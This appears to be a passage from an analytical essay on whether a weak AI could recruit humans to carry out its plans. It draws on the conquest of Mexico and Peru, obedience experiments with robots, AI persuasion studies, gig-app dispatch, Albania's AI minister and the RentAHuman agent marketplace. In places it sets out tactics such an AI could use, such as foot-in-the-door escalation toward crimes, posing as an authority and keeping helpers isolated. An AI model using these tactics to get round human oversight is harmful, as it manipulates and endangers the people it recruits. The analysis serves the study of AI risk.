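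Pizarro's conquest of Peru shows that others could copy the method. He interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. He arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He invited the emperor to a meeting, took him hostage and gave orders through him for months. Relying on a ruler who cooperated under threat was risky, though. The Spaniards later ruled through Manco Inca, who escaped, led a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements before he gave up.

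Afonso's case is a better answer to the objection about disease, because neither plague nor civil war helped him. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons. By 1513 he held strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, again with the help of local allies. However, he had more support from Portugal than Cortés had from Spain, and he wanted only the ports. The reader who disputed Cortés's control of Mexico called these holdings tenuous and the Portuguese a very minor power in the region.

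Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes, saying that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes", but Dyck's review includes some failures. Pedro de Alvarado, who had served under Cortés, tried to seize the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. Many of his Indigenous helpers died in the snow of the Andes, and by the time he got across, a rival Spaniard had arrived first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela for only 28 years. Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are occasionally possible, which a few failures don't refute, but they do make it harder to say how often a small force with local helpers would win.

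### The premises the conquest can test

The conquest of Mexico strongly supports the premise that people can supply what a weak party lacks, since about 99% of the besieging army was not Spanish. It also gives some support to the premise that enough helpers will continue despite setbacks, because the Tlaxcalans kept fighting after a disastrous retreat and an epidemic. But they were fighting an old enemy and would have had reasons to go on without Cortés, while a stranger hired online to deliver a parcel has no such reason. Some allies also turned against the Spaniards. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikels fought on Alvarado's side but later rebelled twice.

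Cortés was an intelligent man who could adapt his promises to each ally, so his case can't show whether a program that isn't very intelligent could get people to act. It also gives little evidence about whether a program could check what its helpers had done, because Cortés was there in person and could see whether an allied army had turned up.

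## Experiments on whether people do what a machine says or asks

Cortés was clever enough to work out what each ally wanted to hear. Experiments can help show whether a program could get people to act without being clever, because researchers can keep an instruction the same and change only who gives it. Some of them test orders, in which the speaker claims authority over the listener. Others test advice, which people can ignore, or requests for a signature or a donation.

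### Orders over the telephone

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, published the best-known experiment on obedience in 1963. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the set-up. Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 and told them that he was studying the effect of punishment on learning. Each man sat at a panel with 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts, and had to give a "learner" in the next room a stronger shock after each wrong answer. The shocks were fake and the learner was acting. If a man wanted to stop, the experimenter used up to four prepared "prods" to tell him to go on. All 40 men went to at least 300 volts, and 65% went to 450.

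The experimenter had a laboratory, a title and four scripted sentences, so he didn't need to be persuasive. A very simple program could follow the same script, since it would only have to detect that someone wanted to stop and then play the next sentence.

But the experimenter was also in the room. In a later variation, he gave the first instructions in person, then left and gave the rest by telephone. Only about one man in five went to 450 volts. Some men told him they were raising the voltage when they were repeatedly pressing the lowest switch. An AI that gives orders by phone or email is in a similar position, and it may get the same false reports.

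A series of hoax calls in the United States shows that a voice on the telephone can sometimes be much more effective. For at least ten years, a man claiming to be a police officer rang restaurants and grocery shops, mostly in small towns, and talked managers into strip-searching their employees. People reported more than 70 such calls in 30 states. In 2004, a call to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, lasted about three hours and led to the sexual assault of an 18-year-old employee. It ended after a maintenance worker refused to take part and the manager rang her own boss. Police arrested a suspect that year and said the calls then stopped, but a jury later acquitted him.

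The caller may have done better than Milgram's experimenter partly because he only had to convince the manager, who already had authority over the employee and was standing next to her. Cortés used Moctezuma in much the same way. The caller also claimed to be a police officer. Most people obey the police without asking for proof, and a manager might fear trouble for obstructing them.

The other reason is that nobody knows how many managers hung up. Suppose one manager in five would obey, the same share as in Milgram's telephone variation. A caller who tried ten restaurants would then have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of finding at least one who obeyed. A program can make many calls cheaply, so it may not matter much that most people refuse. Refusals matter more if the plan has to stay secret, since each person who refuses may call the real police.

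In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling tested whether hospital nurses would follow orders given by telephone. A stranger rang them, said he was a doctor and told them to give a patient 20 mg of an unfamiliar drug, twice the maximum dose on the label. Of 22 nurses, 21 were ready to do it. Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. This time 16 of 18 refused. This suggests that people are most likely to obey a false authority when they are alone and don't know much about the task. Someone who runs an errand for an AI will often be in that situation.

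### Robots that tell people to continue

Researchers at the University of Manitoba in Canada gave a robot a version of Milgram's script, in an experiment they described in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants had to rename hundreds of computer files from "jpg" to "png", Discover magazine reported. The experimenter was a 27-year-old man in a lab coat for half of them and a Nao robot for the rest. The Nao was 58 cm tall, had a child's voice and was introduced as having advanced AI. Anyone who tried to quit heard "Please continue. We need more data", and then more demanding prods if they insisted.

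When the small plastic robot gave the orders, 46% of participants kept doing a pointless task until the experiment ended after 80 minutes. The researchers had expected people to ignore the robot. The man had much more authority, with 86% obeying him to the end.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, reported a series of these experiments with different robots. They found no effect from the type of robot, or from whether participants thought it was acting by itself or being controlled by a person. They suggest that whether people see the robot as an authority matters more. This fits with Milgram's results, where the experimenter's position seems to have mattered more than what he said, though the robot experiments could have missed a real difference.

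*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* describes two similar studies in which participants searched for targets on a screen and a coach urged them to keep practising when they asked to stop. The coach was a person, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. The second study added another robot, Baxter, and took its participants from a group with a strict chain of command. People complied with the robots for up to 11 minutes, though less than with the human. It made little difference how human the robot looked or whether it was in the room or on a live video link. This suggests that an AI with no body might also get people to comply.

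Renaming files is harmless, but *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) tested whether people would obey a robot that told them to give electric shocks to someone in the next room. Twenty people took orders from the robot and 20 from a professor, and obedience was very high in both groups. According to Science in Poland, a news service, the researchers had to stop at 150 volts, or ten switches, because experiments of this kind are no longer allowed to go higher. This limit makes the result hard to interpret, because all of Milgram's men went past 150 volts. A robot with much less authority than a professor might still get nearly everyone that far.

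Another study at the same university used a tedious task and left more room for a difference between obedience to a human and to a robot. Researchers randomly assigned people to work under a human or under Pepper, a humanoid robot. According to SWPS University, 63% obeyed the robot, compared with 75% who obeyed the human, and people worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot.

In most of these comparisons, people obeyed the robot less than they obeyed a person, but still a good deal. However, the robot's authority depended on the people running the experiment. A university had invited the participants, and a researcher had told them that the robot was in charge. An AI that emails a stranger doesn't have that backing, unless it can convincingly pretend to have it.

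The robots also had only a few prepared sentences. A language model could respond to what a participant said, for instance by explaining why the files needed new names. This might keep more people working, but a bad explanation might make them doubt the task more than no explanation would.

### A robot that had already got lost

A weak AI will make mistakes, so it needs people who will keep helping after they see some. Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested this with a staged fire, described in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot controlled by a hidden researcher first led each participant to a meeting room. For half of them it did this badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, it sometimes went into the wrong room and drove in circles before finding the right one.

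While the participant was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was there, lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The participant could also leave through the doorway they had entered by, which had exit signs. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it get lost.

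The researchers then tried worse failures with a few more people. In one version, someone told the participants beforehand that the robot had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Some people still tried to go there, and most didn't leave the way they had come in.

Robinette's team suggest that people had come to see the robot as an authority figure and were more likely to trust it when they had little time. The words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side gave it a sort of official role. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

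The participants may also have had less worrying reasons to follow the robot, such as guessing that there was no real fire or wanting to be polite. The experiment gives some evidence that one earlier mistake doesn't necessarily stop people from following a machine. But it only compared a reliable robot with an unreliable one, so it doesn't show that people would follow a robot more readily than a human guide.

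Even if the participants believed in the fire, they had to decide in seconds. A helper who has a day to think about a strange message from an AI may remember the AI's earlier mistakes or ask a friend what to do.

### Dishonest advice

An AI that can't give orders may still be able to make people feel better about something they already want to do. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number. The researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of the participants, from 50p for a one to £3 for a six. Everyone therefore had a reason to lie, and no one could catch them.

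Most participants first read a short piece of advice that encouraged them either to be honest or to lie. Some of the advice came from other people and some from GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A separate group read no advice.

If everyone had been honest, the average report would have been 3.5. Without advice it was 3.98, so some people lied without any encouragement. The average rose to 4.59 after dishonest advice from the AI and to 4.58 after dishonest advice from a person. Participants who knew the advice came from an AI reported 4.61 on average, so telling them made no difference. Those who didn't know guessed the source correctly about half the time, no better than chance.

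Honest advice, which asked people to give up money, had no detectable effect, whether it came from a person or the AI. The dishonest advice encouraged people to do what paid them more, and those who read it rated lying as more common and easier to justify. An AI recruiter might therefore fairly easily convince people that a well-paid job that is slightly wrong is excusable, but find it much harder to get them to make a sacrifice.

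The effect was also small in money, since an increase of 0.6 on the die was worth about 30p to a participant picked for payment. Nobody was hurt or risked prison.

In four experiments by other researchers, however, with 1,701 participants in total, people followed unethical instructions from a human supervisor more than they followed the same kind of instructions from an AI supervisor. The two results may be compatible. Instructions depend on the authority of whoever gives them, and people may not think an AI has much. Advice to cheat only has to provide an excuse, which an AI may do as well as a person.

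GPT-J, already an unimpressive model in 2023, had a lot of human help in writing advice that corrupted people. Leib and colleagues trained it on advice that people had written for the experiment. Human coders then threw out incoherent or unclear texts, and the researchers randomly chose 20 AI texts of each type from the rest. They screened the human advice in the same way. The experiment shows that screened texts from a small model can work as well as human ones, but a small model that sent out everything it wrote would probably do worse.

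### Requests for money and signatures

The largest experiments with recent language models involve requests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The firm had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and the researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, with prizes for the best.

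Participants had a text conversation, usually lasting about ten minutes, with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Compared with that group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21p more.

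Claude was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. But the experiment was conducted in writing, which suits a language model, while canvassers normally rely on meeting people. Much of Claude's advantage also came from larger donations by people who would have given something anyway. The share of participants who donated at all was only six percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers. That share matters more for recruiting than the size of the donations, because a plan needs people who agree to help.

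The same researchers ran contests over political opinions. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics and paid them for about eight hours of preparation. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The debaters moved participants 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AIs moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap only slightly.

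An AI that changes people's opinions may not change what they do, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. To sign, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address and agree to receive emails from the campaign.

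A conversation with an AI, lasting about seven minutes on average, raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Telling the AI to provide facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures.

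Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The debate contests are therefore a poor guide to how well an AI could recruit helpers. It may not need to out-argue a world champion if it can find people who already agree with it and ask them to act. Cortés similarly recruited most of his army from people who already wanted Tenochtitlan defeated.

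One task in the first petition experiment took some effort. Participants could click on a screen up to 100 times, and each click earned 3p for the campaign. Talking to an AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. This is weak evidence, from one dull task, that people who will sign something for an AI may not work much harder for it.

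### How weak a persuasive AI can be

Two earlier papers that Hackenburg and colleagues build on suggest that a model's size is not the main factor in how persuasive it is, at least for opinions. This matters because the weak-AI argument would be less worrying if only the largest models could persuade people. A model that large might be dangerous anyway, and few people could build one. One paper tested single political messages and found diminishing returns as models got larger. The other, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), compared several ways to make a model more persuasive. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51% and better prompts by as much as 27%, while making the model larger helped less.

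Someone with a modest model could therefore make it more persuasive without building a bigger one. They would need either the skill to train it or a good prompt, which is much easier to copy. A prompt is a little like the speeches Sobol recorded in advance, except that its writer only has to describe the approach instead of writing every word.

Prompts seem to matter less for actions. In the second petition experiment, the best of the eight prompts raised signing by 23.7 percentage points and the worst by 16.2. So an AI that uses a less effective method may get fewer helpers, but still many. The results were also fairly similar across models, though all the models were advanced ones from large companies. None of these experiments used a model as small as GPT-J to collect signatures or donations.

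The AI won the debate contests because it could write longer replies much faster. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short replies at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Persuasion rose with the number of claims. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

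The slowed-down AI still matched some of the world's best debaters, so its messages must have been good as well as quick. A small model can also write quickly and make false claims, but it would probably lose much of the advantage if it contradicted itself or forgot what the other person had said.

A language model with no body or money can already persuade better than most people, at least in writing. The other sort of weak AI, a fixed set of rules like the Daemon, still needs someone to write its words in advance.

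### From one conversation to weeks of work

The plans that people worry about would take much longer than these experiments. The file-renaming task took 80 minutes, and the conversations about donations took ten minutes. In such a plan, a helper may have to rent a van on Monday, drive it on Friday, and keep quiet about it for months.

Persuasion fades over months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Among those who answered the opinion questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points, usually about ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also gave people from the donation experiment another £1, about four and a half months after they had talked to Claude or a canvasser. Neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated this time.

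An AI could easily deal with this by talking to its helpers again. Some people already talk to chatbots every day and become attached to them. But the researchers tested the effect of a conversation months later and leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen it. People might also get tired of an AI that keeps asking for things.

Most participants had little to lose. They gave up part of a £1 bonus, an email address or time that researchers were paying for. Leib's participants could lie without risk of punishment. Someone who helps with a burglary could lose their job or go to prison, so an AI would have to offer much more, or hide the purpose of the task. None of these experiments tested whether people would knowingly commit a crime for a machine, let alone keep doing so for weeks.

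The hoax calls come closest to that, because the managers took part in serious abuse. But they thought they were helping the police, and the caller was a person. The longest calls lasted only hours, and with more time, more of the managers might have rung someone to check, as the one in Kentucky eventually did. The second hospital experiment also suggests that people are much harder to fool when they can ask a colleague.

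On the other hand, an AI that had weeks could start with a small request. Milgram's men began at 15 volts, and presumably few of them would have agreed to start at 450. In the petition experiments, one of the more effective prompts had the AI get a series of small commitments from people before asking them to sign, which raised signing by 20.6 percentage points. An AI might ask someone to deliver a letter, then a parcel, and only later to do something illegal. By then the person might trust the AI or feel too involved to stop.

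Researchers could test some of this by paying people to do harmless errands for an AI over several weeks, but they could not ethically test whether the errands would lead to a real crime. Even experiments with fake shocks now have to stop at 150 volts. For longer and riskier cooperation, the best evidence will probably come from workplaces where people already take orders from software and from real incidents.

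## Software that already gives orders: ride-hailing dispatch and Albania's AI minister

Millions of people already take instructions from software at work, many of them for years. Ride-hailing and food-delivery companies use programs to assign work, set pay and evaluate the results, a practice called algorithmic management. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister gave an AI system the title of minister. In both cases an institution gave the software some authority, so it didn't have to gain any on its own.

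### One driver's shift

Suppose a driver called Ana opens a ride-hailing app at five in the afternoon. Apps vary by company and city, but most would direct her in roughly the same way. A map shows her where fares are higher because passengers outnumber the available drivers nearby. She goes there because she hopes to earn more, though nobody has ordered her to.

The dispatch program then offers her a trip, and she has a few seconds to accept it. If she does, the app gives her directions and follows her phone's location, so the company can see when she arrives and whether she takes a strange route. Afterwards the passenger rates her out of five stars. She may get a bonus if she finishes a certain number of trips by midnight, so she accepts two more when she would rather go home. If her average rating falls too low, the company can deactivate her account so that she can no longer work there.

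Ride-hailing dispatch uses the same task loop as in *Daemon*, but the results are much easier to check because each ride leaves a record from start to finish and the passenger inspects the work without pay.

The app also leaves some of the costs with Ana. In Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a call for better protection of gig workers, people in the United States and a dozen other countries described spending 30 to 50% of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. If Ana waited that long and her trips paid €20 an hour, she would earn €10 to €14 per hour at work, before fuel. Some workers also said bonuses and ratings had pushed them to accept unsafe jobs.

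### Simple rules and very many people

Not much of this requires intelligence. A program could run a crude taxi service by offering each trip to the nearest free driver, raising the fare if nobody accepted, and closing any account with an average rating below 4.6. Real companies use far more complicated software, which saves them time and money, but even the crude program could direct every driver who signed up.

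It could do so because the company does the difficult part, supplying the contract, customers, pay and penalties, and employing engineers and support staff to deal with the software's mistakes. Ana trusts the app to pay her because it paid her last week. The software in Brain's *Manna* also had a company's support from its first day in the restaurant.

Human Rights Watch says the EU has 43 million gig workers. That figure seems to be a forecast. *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, gives an estimate of over 28 million for 2022 and a prediction of 43 million by 2025. Platform work also includes cleaning, care and translation, so neither number measures how many people a dispatch program directs through a whole shift, but even a small fraction of 28 million would be far more people than Cortés ever had on his side.

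### Why drivers carry on, and how they resist

Of the four reasons for complying, payment matters most here, and the threat of deactivation reinforces it. The pay can be very low. A survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, published in March 2026 and cited by Human Rights Watch, found that they worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. A German study from the same year found that delivery riders had nearly one traffic accident a year, and about five in their first year.

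People keep working under these conditions, which is good evidence for the fourth premise, that enough helpers will carry on. Any one of them can leave, since a company whose courier quits after his third accident only needs to find another. But many who stay may have no better job available, and a program can't create that situation by itself.

Drivers do resist. Some Uber and Lyft drivers interviewed for *Working with Machines* (2015), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, switched off the app's driver mode to avoid requests they didn't want. Others have acted together. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport were all turning off their apps for a minute or two. This looked like a shortage of drivers, so the software raised the fares, and the drivers then turned their apps back on. Couriers for the American delivery company DoorDash ran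 a campaign called #DeclineNow, urging each other to refuse any order that paid less than $7.

The airport drivers took advantage of a program that could count the apps that were switched on but couldn't tell a real shortage from a staged one. Some of Milgram's men fooled the experimenter in a similar way when he gave orders by telephone. A company can have engineers correct such a weakness, but a fixed set of rules with no company maintaining it would go on paying the higher fare.

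All of these drivers wanted better terms, and none were trying to stop the taxi service. They could also find each other at the airport or in online groups and share what they knew. Someone who runs a single errand for an AI may not know that other helpers exist, which makes collective resistance much harder. But a helper in an illegal plan has a crime to report, unlike a driver who is angry with Uber.

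### Human review in European and Californian law

Workers can also resist through the law, because a ride-hailing company can be located, sued and fined. The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) required member states to put its rules into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers businesses that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them.

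The EU's directive on platform work treats an app's instructions as the company's. It presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, and the platform then has to prove otherwise. According to Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), those facts include automated monitoring and decision-making, and a contract that calls the worker self-employed matters little if the app manages that person in practice.

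The directive also bans dismissal by algorithm. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that platforms must explain how their systems monitor and evaluate people, and that workers can contest important decisions and ask for a human to review them. Human Rights Watch adds that platforms may not monitor private conversations, track off-duty workers or predict who will join a union. Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025) also lists data on workers' emotional state as forbidden. These bans matter for the fourth premise because a program that could predict who was about to resist could stop sending them work before they did.

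Most governments were late. By the end of November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had transposed the directive, according to Human Rights Watch, and eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. Some workers already had part of the protection, because Spain and Belgium had introduced their own presumptions of employment in 2021 and 2023, as Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive* notes. Poland's draft would let labour inspectors themselves reclassify workers, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). The European Commission can take late governments to court, but Human Rights Watch suspects that some are waiting, hoping the EU will weaken the rules.

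California has a narrower law, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect in July 2027. Employers may not discipline or dismiss an employee based solely on an automated system's output. If they rely mainly on that output, a person must corroborate the decision. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a program that reads time cards and flags someone as often absent. If the reviewer finds the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the program's output.

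How much this changes depends on what the reviewer looks at. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says reviewers must bring their own evidence, but National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) says they may also use the information underlying the output. A reviewer who looks only at the ratings the program used will probably agree with the program. Reviewers with hundreds of cases may also develop the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

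The law also protects employees, but ride-hailing drivers in California generally work as independent contractors, so it would probably do little for Ana if she drove in Los Angeles. A broader bill would have covered contractors, but Newsom vetoed it in 2025. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom objected, among other things, to the bill's limits on using customer ratings as the main data for employment decisions. Ride-hailing companies rely heavily on those ratings to check their drivers' work.

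### Diella's first year as a minister

Diella has the title of minister but comparatively little practical power, whereas dispatch software has a great deal of practical power and no title. Diella, whose name means "sun" in Albanian, started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, according to Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025). That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted at the time that the government had given no details of how people would supervise it.

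If Rama had kept this promise, Diella would be a very good example of a program with borrowed authority. Companies would have accepted its awards and officials would have paid out the money because of the office it held, so it wouldn't have had to persuade anyone.

That does not seem to have happened. Almost a year later, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). The head of the public procurement agency told the network that the project was "still in development" and that the technical specifications were barely finished. Diella has no building, staff or budget of its own. Its best-known official act was a pre-recorded video shown in parliament, in which it appeared as a woman in traditional dress and said it had no personal interests.

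Rama has since retreated. In November 2026 he presented a new centralised procurement system in which technology will support every step but people will make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government release. He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he says that, contrary to the original idea, the process won't be "closed off on Diella’s screen" and losing bidders will be able to check it by hand.

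### The constitutional case

The decrees that appointed Rama and his cabinet made him responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party challenged that part of the decrees. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and giving the prime minister duties found in neither the constitution nor the law. In NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), the party says only parliament can create a body of ministerial rank.

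The Constitutional Court dismissed the case on procedural grounds on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. The court found that the passages addressed only the prime minister and set no general rule it could review, and that the members of parliament had not shown that anyone had infringed their powers. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the court did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional.

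According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the court found that Diella is a software platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. A technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. So an official with the legal power to award a contract must still make the award themselves, and remains responsible if Diella's analysis was wrong. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court wants human oversight and a way to suspend such a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

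The court also held that the rules on who may become a minister, and on which other posts a minister may hold, don't apply to Diella because it isn't a person. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes this part of the judgment. The reasoning makes sense if Diella is only a tool, but two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented because the government presents it as more than that. They argued that a minister must be a human being who carries political and legal responsibility, and that the title is not just a matter of image.

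The title "virtual minister" remained in use after the ruling. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports that the "virtual minister" presented the new procurement model in a video message on 17 November, eight days after the court published its reasons.

### Power for the software or cover for its operators

So far the office has given Diella almost no power, because people still make the decisions. Diella could still be useful to the people who run it. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* argues that a minister who seems incorruptible protects the state politically in the area where Albanians trust it least.

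An example shows how such cover could work. Suppose Diella scores each bid out of 100 for price and for experience. Company A gets 90 for price and 50 for experience, while Company B gets 60 and 90. If price counts for 60% of the total, A wins by 74 to 72. If the two count equally, B wins by 75 to 70. Whoever sets the weights can choose the winner, and the loser may not think to ask who set them if the award comes from a machine with no friends or relatives.

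El País (Uruguay) reports that prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the state agency that developed and runs Diella, over claims that its officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. The agency's director faces charges and is under house arrest. Nobody has found signs that anyone used Diella to rig tenders, but it can't make procurement honest if dishonest people control its criteria and data.

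The court's ruling gives officials less legal cover, because they can't blame the software for their decisions. Rama's promise that losing bidders can check the process by hand should help too, if the government keeps it. Political cover is harder to remove, because a voter who hears that "the AI minister" chose a road builder may not know that the law holds a particular official responsible.

### Whose plan the software carries out

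One objection to both cases is that neither is an AI acting through people, because the dispatch software carries out Uber's plan and Diella carries out the Albanian government's. If the dispatch program started sending drivers to the wrong places, Uber would lose money, notice the problem and fix the program. Drivers obey the program because a company they know about pays them, and they would presumably stop if the company disowned it.

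I think this objection is right about who made the plan, and it rules out the two cases as examples of an AI pursuing its own ends.

They are better evidence about the second premise, because they show that people will follow instructions from simple software for years once somebody has arranged the contract and the pay.

The objection also assumes that only the owner can use the arrangement. A courier app takes orders from anyone with an account and a working card, and the courier rarely learns who the customer is or why the parcel has to move. An AI agent with its user's payment details could book a delivery, and the courier would go on the app's instructions. The agent could order only what the app offers, such as a ride or a delivery. For other jobs, it would need a marketplace that lets clients describe the work.

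## RentAHuman: a marketplace where AI agents pay people for errands

RentAHuman is a website where clients, including AI agents, can hire people for almost any job. Software engineer Alexander Liteplo and co-founder Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). GPT-4 had already used a hired worker in a 2023 test, but RentAHuman was the first site of its kind to attract much attention. It lets an agent do everything from finding a person to paying them.

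### From posting a task to releasing the money

RentAHuman's guide for agents gives the example of an agent that needs someone to collect a parcel from a post office. The agent can open an account with a name and an email address, without any person's approval. It connects to the site through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give language models outside tools. It can then search for people by skill, price or name, read their reviews and message them. It can also post the task with a price, $35 in this example, and wait for people to apply. A single task can have places for up to 500 people.

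Once the agent has chosen someone, the client has to pay. Ordinary accounts get a link to a payment page. The money stays in escrow until the client has checked the worker's evidence, such as a photo of the parcel. A client who thinks the work is bad can open a dispute, which freezes the payment until a RentAHuman administrator decides.

If a client does nothing, the site may pay the worker anyway. In one of the guide's examples, it releases the money two days after the deadline. This protects workers from clients who disappear, but an agent that crashes can end up paying for work that nobody has checked.

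An agent on RentAHuman can ask the worker for evidence that a task was done, whereas the Daemon had to search the news for it. Zhu and Cai count a result as verifiable only if evidence from outside the model's own account can confirm it. A worker's photo meets that test, but the worker has a reason to fake it in order to get paid.

People are still involved behind the agents. According to the guide, a human operator is supposed to pay for some bookings through the link, and a human administrator has to settle disputes. At launch the site paid workers only in cryptocurrency. By July 2026, API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a profile of the site's technical features, listed card payments and controls on how much an agent can spend. A user who gives an agent money and sets a limit may not have to approve each job.

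### Half a million people and about 300 tasks

People signed up quickly. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported more than 130 sign-ups on the first night and, according to Liteplo, 10,000 within 48 hours, but called the site "probably just a gimmick". Soon afterwards, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported that the site claimed more than 81,000 workers but only about 80 active agents, or roughly a thousand people per agent. Apparently, few of the workers had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed to get paid.

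Within two weeks the site claimed 539,000 workers, and on 20 February its homepage gave a total of 12,049 tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by the independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, collected every task publicly visible that day and found 303. Those 303 tasks had exactly 12,049 places for workers. The match makes it more likely that the site was counting places in its current tasks, so that one task with 500 places counted as 500 tasks. The paper suggests instead that the homepage figure covers the site's whole history. If the site was counting places, it had about 1,800 registered people for every task.

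Clients had filled only 295 of the 12,049 places, or 2.4%, though the study also gives the share as 0.8%. They had marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of those had no recorded worker. The researchers suspect that some clients get what they want from the application itself and then disappear. One researcher applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The client never accepted the application or paid. This was a single trial, and clients may also have closed tasks that were tests or jokes. But Ars Technica's reporter had a similar experience that month, earning nothing in two days.

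The number of applications matters more for the weak-AI argument. The median task got 29, so an agent with money would have had little trouble finding volunteers. The possibility of payment was apparently enough to attract them. But applying takes only a few minutes, and hardly anyone got far enough to show whether they would do the job well or keep going if something went wrong.

People could do more than nine in ten of the jobs remotely. It's also unclear whether agents posted most of them. About two thirds (204 of 303) came through the ordinary website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. These counts are only a rough guide to who posted the jobs, because a person can use the API and a program can operate a browser. Some accounts look automated, such as one that posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds. Workers could hardly tell which tasks came from agents, because 300 of the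 303 carried the label "human", including every task posted through the API or MCP.

### The company in late 2026

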